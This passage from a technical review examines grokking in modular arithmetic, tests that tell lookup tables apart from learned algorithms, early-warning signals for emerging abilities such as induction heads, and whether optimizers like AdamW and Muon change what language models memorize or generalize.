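The wrong answers still score 0, so the filtered table gets all nine questions right, although it contained only three of the answers. Janati and colleagues confirmed this with modulus 113 and a table of 3,830 training answers. Filtering raised its accuracy on unseen questions from about 1% to 100% in all five splits of the data. If the table also weights each entry by how rare its answer is in the training set, a single frequency is enough. Good performance with few frequencies therefore doesn't prove that a network has learned an algorithm either.

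The warning matters most before grokking. In one AdamW run, filtering gave 95% accuracy at step 3,000, when the unfiltered network answered only 0.3% of unseen questions correctly. The filtered accuracy could come from an early form of the algorithm or from a lookup table combined with the filter.

Removing the sum waves is more informative than keeping only those waves. Without them, the lookup table still answered all its training questions correctly, while the trained networks dropped to about 1% on training and unseen questions together. Another test averages only over unseen questions, leaving out the one being answered. A lookup table stores no answers to these questions, so memorized answers can't contribute to the average, but five Muon networks still scored 98 to 100% shortly before their collapse.

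One of the checks by Sager and colleagues has the same weakness. They fitted waves in a + b − c to the logits for the training pairs, and the fitted waves alone answered every held-out pair correctly. A lookup table would also pass this check, because its training logits are 1 where a + b − c is zero modulo P and 0 elsewhere, and waves can reproduce that pattern exactly. A better check, which does not group questions by answer, kept only some of the frequencies in the weights attached to each input. The Adam network answered 97% of held-out pairs correctly with the strongest 8 of the 15 frequencies, against 58% with 8 random ones.

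They did not report this second check for Muon or most of the other optimizers. For those, the best evidence is a direct comparison of logits. The logits of a Muon network and an Adam network from a different random start had a correlation of 0.41, the same as for two Adam networks from different starts. So changing the optimizer made no more difference to the outputs than changing the random start. But the waves in a + b − c explain only about half of the variation in these networks' logits, so the shared algorithm does not fully describe what they compute.

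## Can anyone predict or steer which solution a larger model will learn?

Nobody can yet reliably predict or steer which solution a large language model will learn. In small networks, researchers can forecast some changes, and they can steer training toward an algorithm when the data allow one. For larger models, most comparisons of optimizers measure only the loss, which doesn't show whether a model has stored facts or learned rules. This matters in practice because developers have already pretrained large models such as Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 with Muon or its variants, as Li, Gai and colleagues note.

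### Predicting before training

*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (Song and Ye, 2026) treats grokking as a race between memorizing and generalizing. Song and Ye measured how long two-layer transformers of many sizes take to fit random answers and how long they take to reach 99% held-out accuracy on division modulo a prime. A network should grok if memorizing is faster, and learn the algorithm without a delay if generalizing is faster.

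Larger networks memorize faster. These transformers could store about 0.785 bits per weight, and the time to memorize depended on f, the fraction of this capacity that the answers fill:

memorization time ≈ 12.07 × e^(11.1 f) epochs

Half of the division table modulo 97 holds about 31,000 bits, enough to fill a network with 39,000 weights. By this formula, a network with 78,000 weights needs about 3,100 epochs to memorize the same number of random answers, and one with 390,000 weights needs about 37 epochs.

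For ten primes from 97 to 139, Song and Ye compared the network size at which the two times cross with the smallest size that grokked in all ten runs. The rank correlation was 0.988, but the predicted size was typically 48% too large. The error also changed with weight decay, learning rate and task, so each training setup needs its own calibration. Measuring the two times required training networks of each size on the task itself, so this was not yet a forecast.

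Song and Ye tested the method more strictly by extrapolating to larger primes. The fitted curves implied that above a prime of about 168, there would be no network size at which every run grokked. They still found such sizes at 173, 181 and 191, but none at 193, 197 or 199. The method predicts only whether a network memorizes on its way to the algorithm, not which solution it ends with. Song and Ye varied several training settings but not the update rule.

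### Weight norm and singular values as warning signs

The weight norm often falls too late to serve as a warning. *ILDR* (2026), a paper on early detection, reports that the norm usually shifts at or after the rise in held-out accuracy. The norm can also increase during grokking, as Prieto and colleagues found and *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* (2026) later reported for training without weight decay.

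Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, tested several signals as alarms, using 466 runs on modular arithmetic and handwritten digits. On the digits, an alarm based on the norm gave useful warning in ordinary runs, but when Howe intervened to hold the norm at other values, the median warning time fell to zero. A forecaster that combined several signals gave 10,400 steps of warning in ordinary runs, about 60% of the delay, but it failed under the same interventions. The interventions changed the features that had kept its false alarms low. Switching optimizers could cause the same problem, since it changes how the norm develops.

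Other warning signs measure how much of a weight matrix's strength lies in a few directions. *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) fits a power law to the distribution of these strengths. A smaller exponent means a few very large strengths dominate. In a network trained without weight decay for ten million steps, the exponent fell below 2 around the time held-out accuracy collapsed, after step 1,000,000. The other measures in the comparison did not predict this collapse. On modular addition, however, *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking* found that the exponent was distorted, so researchers also had to inspect the distribution by eye.

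Such results need confirmation. A similar measure that Howe tested, based on singular values, at first seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning. On fresh runs, it raised false alarms for networks that had learned the wrong structure, and it mostly detected Howe's own interventions.

The optimizer also changes these measures directly. The stable rank of a matrix is the sum of its squared singular values divided by the largest of them. *Optimizer-Model Consistency* (Liu, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports an average stable rank of 66 for GPT-2 models pretrained with AdamW and 115 for those pretrained with Muon. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* (2026) measured the weight changes when existing language models were trained further, and found stable ranks of 5 to 19 with AdamW and 359 to 656 with Muon. A threshold calibrated on AdamW runs could therefore misclassify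 Muon runs, regardless of what the models learned.

### Alarms based on outputs and gradients

Wang, Ying and Kanamori (2026), in *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions*, looked in a network's outputs for a warning that its solution might be about to change. They trained two-layer transformers on modular addition and tracked the probabilities each network gave to the correct answers to 100 training questions. In each stretch of training, they fitted a linear rule to how the distribution of these probabilities changed. They treated a poor fit as a warning.

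They tested the alarm on 17 new runs, of which 5 grokked:

| Alarm rule | Grokking runs detected | False alarms in other runs |
|---|---|---|
| Error above 5 times its baseline | 5 of 5 | 11 of 12 |
| Error above 10 times its baseline, twice in a row | 4 of 5 | 6 of 12 |
| Error above 20 times its baseline | 2 of 5 | 3 of 12 |

With the middle rule, the median warning came 1,068 steps before held-out accuracy reached 99%. On another set of random seeds, the same rule detected none of the grokking runs. Across all thresholds, the error ranked a grokking run above a non-grokking one about 93% of the time, which sounds much better than the results of any single rule in the table. The runs also used different strengths of weight decay, so the alarm may have partly detected the weight decay, which the experimenter already knew.

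Agreement between examples' gradients could in principle distinguish shared rules from separate entries, but there is no comparable error rate for using it as a warning sign. The best recent evidence comes from Amarel and colleagues, who found in fluid simulations that training on flows from one type of starting condition hardly affected predictions for another type, although the same equations govern both. Gradient agreement revealed this lack of shared structure, while test error was low and did not. The measurement has not been shown to work on language models.

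### Forecasting a known circuit

The most accurate forecasts are about induction heads, a transformer circuit that researchers already understand. An induction head continues a repeated sequence by finding its earlier occurrence and copying what came next. It works on sequences the model has never seen in training, so it is an algorithm rather than a lookup table. It depends on an earlier circuit, the previous-token head, which gives each position information about the one before it.

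Howe trained 30 two-layer transformers with identical settings on an artificial language and used the formation of the previous-token head to predict when each would learn to copy. The head formed a median of 975 steps before copying began, about 15% of the training time. Prediction intervals 300 steps wide contained the step at which copying began for all 15 held-out runs. With the rule fixed in advance, they were also correct for all 10 runs of a wider network and 9 of 10 runs in a different language. A fall in the training loss could be used to predict the order in which the runs learned to copy equally well, but only 50 steps in advance.

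Howe also built networks that could not learn to copy, either because the data had no repetitions or because the networks had too few layers. None of them caused a false alarm. But in a language where knowing the previous token helps with other predictions, the alarm went off in all ten runs where the network could not learn to copy. These false alarms disappeared when the alarm also required an early improvement in copying.

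The time between the warning and the new ability more than doubled when Howe halved either the learning rate or the batch size. The ratio was steadier, and the warning came at about 84% of the time to the new ability. A warning at step 5,000 would therefore predict copying at about step 5,930. This rule was right for all five runs at a new learning rate. Its main limitation, which Nanda and colleagues also faced, is that someone has to identify the circuit before anyone can watch for it.

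### Grokking in language-model pretraining

Pretraining differs from the usual grokking experiment because a language model sees most of its text only about once. Li, Fan and Zhou (2025), in *Grokking in LLM Pretraining?*, examined ten saved versions of OLMoE, a language model with 7 billion weights. They counted a training example as memorized once its loss became low and stayed low. Accuracy on the benchmark questions most similar to a group of training examples often rose long after the model had memorized that group. They call this local grokking because it happened at different times for different groups.

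OLMoE is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each input through only some of its parts, called experts. Li, Fan and Zhou recorded these routes and found that after the loss had leveled off, different examples' routes became more alike and each example's route became smoother from layer to layer. Measures of both changes had correlations of at least 0.92 in absolute value with benchmark accuracy in mathematics, code, common sense and chemistry. The training loss had correlations between −0.07 and 0.79, although a loss that predicted accuracy well would have a strongly negative one. The route measures need only training text, so they could let developers run fewer benchmark tests.

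These correlations come from at most ten points in a single training run. Two quantities that both change steadily over time will correlate strongly even if neither affects the other. The analysis had no comparison run that failed to generalize. It also concentrated on benchmark questions that the model eventually answered correctly, which guarantees some late improvement.

It is also unclear whether OLMoE ever had a lookup table for the "memorized" examples. A low loss on a text can come from general knowledge of language, and Li, Fan and Zhou point out that the loss may level off before the model has seen the text. Their definition of memorization requires the loss to stay low until the end of pretraining, so nobody could apply it during the run. The study shows that benchmark performance can improve while the training loss is flat, but the evidence for a switch from a table to an algorithm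 is much weaker than it is for modular addition.

### Why comparisons need equal loss

*Same Pre-training Loss, Better Downstream* (2022) found that language models with the same architecture and pretraining loss can perform differently on later tasks, so loss does not determine what a model can do. But when two optimizers reach different losses, it is hard to tell whether one tends to produce a different kind of solution or its model has simply learned more.

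An experiment by Liu, Wang and Zhang shows the difficulty. They mixed normal text with sequences whose words they had shuffled at random. No grammar or meaning helps to predict the shuffled text, so a model can reproduce it only from memory. The table shows how often each model continued a training sequence correctly for eight tokens:

| Optimizer | Normal text | Shuffled text | Final training loss |
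|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 44.8% | 12.2% | 1.143 |
| AdamW | 49.8% | 7.0% | 1.440 |
| SGD | 60.3% | 1.3% | 2.310 |

They suggest that Muon tends to memorize before it has fully learned the patterns. But the Muon model also had the lowest training loss, and a model can lower its loss on shuffled text only by memorizing, so its higher score on shuffled text may just mean that it had trained further. Its lower score on normal text is harder to explain this way and is the better evidence for their view. However, the normal sequences also came from the training data, so the model could have either memorized a correct continuation or predicted it from patterns.

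Two models can have the same average loss even if one has memorized much more than the other. Suppose a tenth of the training text is shuffled. One model has a loss of 2.0 on normal text and 8.0 on shuffled text, and another has 2.4 and 4.4. Both average 2.6, but the second has memorized far more of the shuffled text. A comparison should report the loss on each kind of text separately.

Measuring too early can also make a difference in learning speed look like a difference in what models can learn. Li, Di and colleagues trained a language model with 35 million weights on 49,152 invented facts about 8,192 people. With Muon, the model soon learned the details that distinguish one person from another, but with SGD its error on those details hardly fell before step 10,000. After step 30,000, all three optimizers tested had reached similar accuracy.

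### Fine-tuning with AdamW and Muon

Several comparisons of optimizers measure not only the loss but also what models retain when they are fine-tuned (trained further on a smaller dataset). Liu, Wang and Zhang found that GPT-2 models forgot less for the same amount of new learning if fine-tuning used the same optimizer as pretraining. Using Muon in both stages was clearly better than using AdamW in both for following instructions and slightly better for code, but slightly worse for mathematics. The Muon model started with a lower loss on all three, including 3.20 against 3.51 on the mathematical questions, so it lost a considerable lead there. Liu, Wang and Zhang attribute this to memorization, but the fine-tuning experiment does not test that explanation directly.

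*The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* found only a modest benefit from keeping the same optimizer, in models with 1.2 billion weights. How much a model forgot depended largely on how far fine-tuning had changed its output probabilities, and similarly so for AdamW and Muon. Comparing optimizers at one learning rate each can therefore confuse the optimizer's effect with the effect of the size of the change. For a similar reason, *Sharpness-aware Orthogonalized Momentum Algorithms* (2026) compares forgetting at the same fine-tuning loss. It excludes its SGD runs, which forgot least but had a clearly higher loss.

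O'Neill, Jayasekara and Partridge (2026), in *Post-Training Science for Supervised Fine-Tuning*, came close to comparing optimizers at equal loss. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion weights, on four business tasks and tuned the learning rate for each optimizer. Muon's held-out loss was lower by at most 0.012, and the two optimizers did about equally well on the tasks. On IFEval, a general test of following instructions, the Muon models scored higher after fine-tuning on each of the four tasks, by an average of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

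The Muon models also ended in flatter regions of the loss. Across the eight selected models, flatness correlated with the IFEval score more closely than loss did. But there was only one model per optimizer and task, so the variation between runs is unknown. IFEval measures retained ability, and the comparison did not test whether the models reason by steps or recall stored answers.

### How tuning can reverse a ranking

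In *On Empirical Comparisons of Optimizers for Deep Learning*, Choi and colleagues (2019) argue that the range of settings researchers search may be the most important factor in published optimizer rankings, and they show that changing this range could reverse a ranking. They argue that a more general optimizer should never do worse than one it can imitate, provided the search is thorough enough.

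Adam can imitate SGD with momentum if its constant ε is large enough to dominate the denominator. For a steady gradient of 0.01, Adam's step is about equal to the learning rate α at the usual ε of 0.00000001, but only about 0.01α if ε is 1. Raising α can restore the step's length. A search that fixes ε at its default never tests these settings. Raising ε would also move the 101-weight model's answer on unseen examples from about 0.5 toward 0.99. The bias that researchers attribute to Adam therefore comes partly from its usual settings.

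*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2026), a large benchmark of eleven optimizers on language models with 130 million to 1.2 billion weights, shows how much tuning still matters. Tuning only the learning rate of a widely copied AdamW recipe made training up to twice as fast, matching the speedup claimed for many new optimizers. Against a well-tuned AdamW, the best optimizers were at most 1.4 times as fast, and only about 1.1 times at the largest size. Using the same settings for different optimizers was also unfair, since the best weight decay was about 0.6 for Lion and 0.1 for AdamW. Rankings could even reverse during a run as the learning rate fell.

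Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained 2,900 models for *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* and ranked the optimizers differently. AdEMAMix and MARS, a variant of AdamW that reduces gradient noise, did best at 720 million weights, whereas Wen and colleagues found Muon and similar matrix-based methods fastest. Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to batch size. Semenov and colleagues ran their most thoroughly tuned experiments with small batches, where averaging out noise helps more. They also found that Muon improved greatly when weight decay applied to all the weights.

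Both benchmarks rank optimizers mainly by held-out loss. If researchers disagree about which optimizer reaches the lowest loss, claims about subtler differences between solutions need at least as much care with tuning.

### The case for choosing an optimizer by its solutions

Steering works in small networks whose training data support both solutions, as the experiments on weight decay and learning signals showed. For language models, there is evidence that the optimizer changes forgetting, robustness and the shape of the weights, but none yet that it moves a model from stored answers to a general procedure. In a test on a model with 30 million weights, for example, Sager and colleagues changed how many neurons the model used but did not identify any algorithm.

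Li, Gai and colleagues nevertheless argue, like Pascanu and colleagues, that developers should choose optimizers by more than the loss. Their evidence is unusually broad, covering nearly 600 pretraining runs and 29,000 fine-tuning runs. Muon was still at a disadvantage after long pretraining when they chose the pretraining settings by the results after fine-tuning instead of by the lowest loss. They propose that pretraining could directly increase the ratio of the correct answer's lead to the spread of the wrong answers. But this ratio and the fine-tuning results did not always start to favor AdamW at the same amount of text, and nobody has yet shown that training for a higher ratio would help.

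Howe argues that forecasting matters for AI safety because developers want advance notice of a model's new abilities. The results support such forecasting for one simple ability in small models. The argument is about monitoring and gives no reason to prefer one optimizer over another.

Comparing released models cannot show whether the optimizer affects which solution a model learns. Kimi K2's developers used a variant of Muon, but their model also differs from others in its data, architecture and later training.

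### A comparison that would isolate the optimizer

A better test would train the same language model once with AdamW and once with Muon, from the same starting weights and on the same text in the same order. The text could include invented facts and two-step questions like those of Wang, Yue and colleagues, and shuffled sequences that the model can only memorize. The test would leave some combinations of facts out of training, but each fact would still appear as the first step in some training questions and the second step in others. The model could then fit the training questions either by memorizing a table of answers or by learning a two-step procedure.

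The researchers would need to run an equally large search over each optimizer's own settings, including ε for Adam and the amount of decay per step. They would choose settings by the loss on ordinary text, so that the search does not select for one solution. They would then repeat the comparison with wider ranges to see whether the result holds.

To compare models at equal loss, they could train each optimizer for several lengths of time, with the learning rate falling to its final value in every run. Saved versions from the middle of one long run would be unsuitable because of the reversals that Wen and colleagues found. The researchers would measure accuracy on the unseen combinations and exact recall of the shuffled text at each level of loss on the training questions. They would also replace the internal vector for the intermediate fact to test whether the model uses that vector.

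Training from several random starts in each setting would show how much of any difference is due to chance. Comparing Muon with a version that skips orthogonalization but takes steps of the same length would separate the effect of its updates' direction from the effect of their size. If AdamW and Muon still differed on the unseen combinations at equal loss, the update rule would be the most likely cause.
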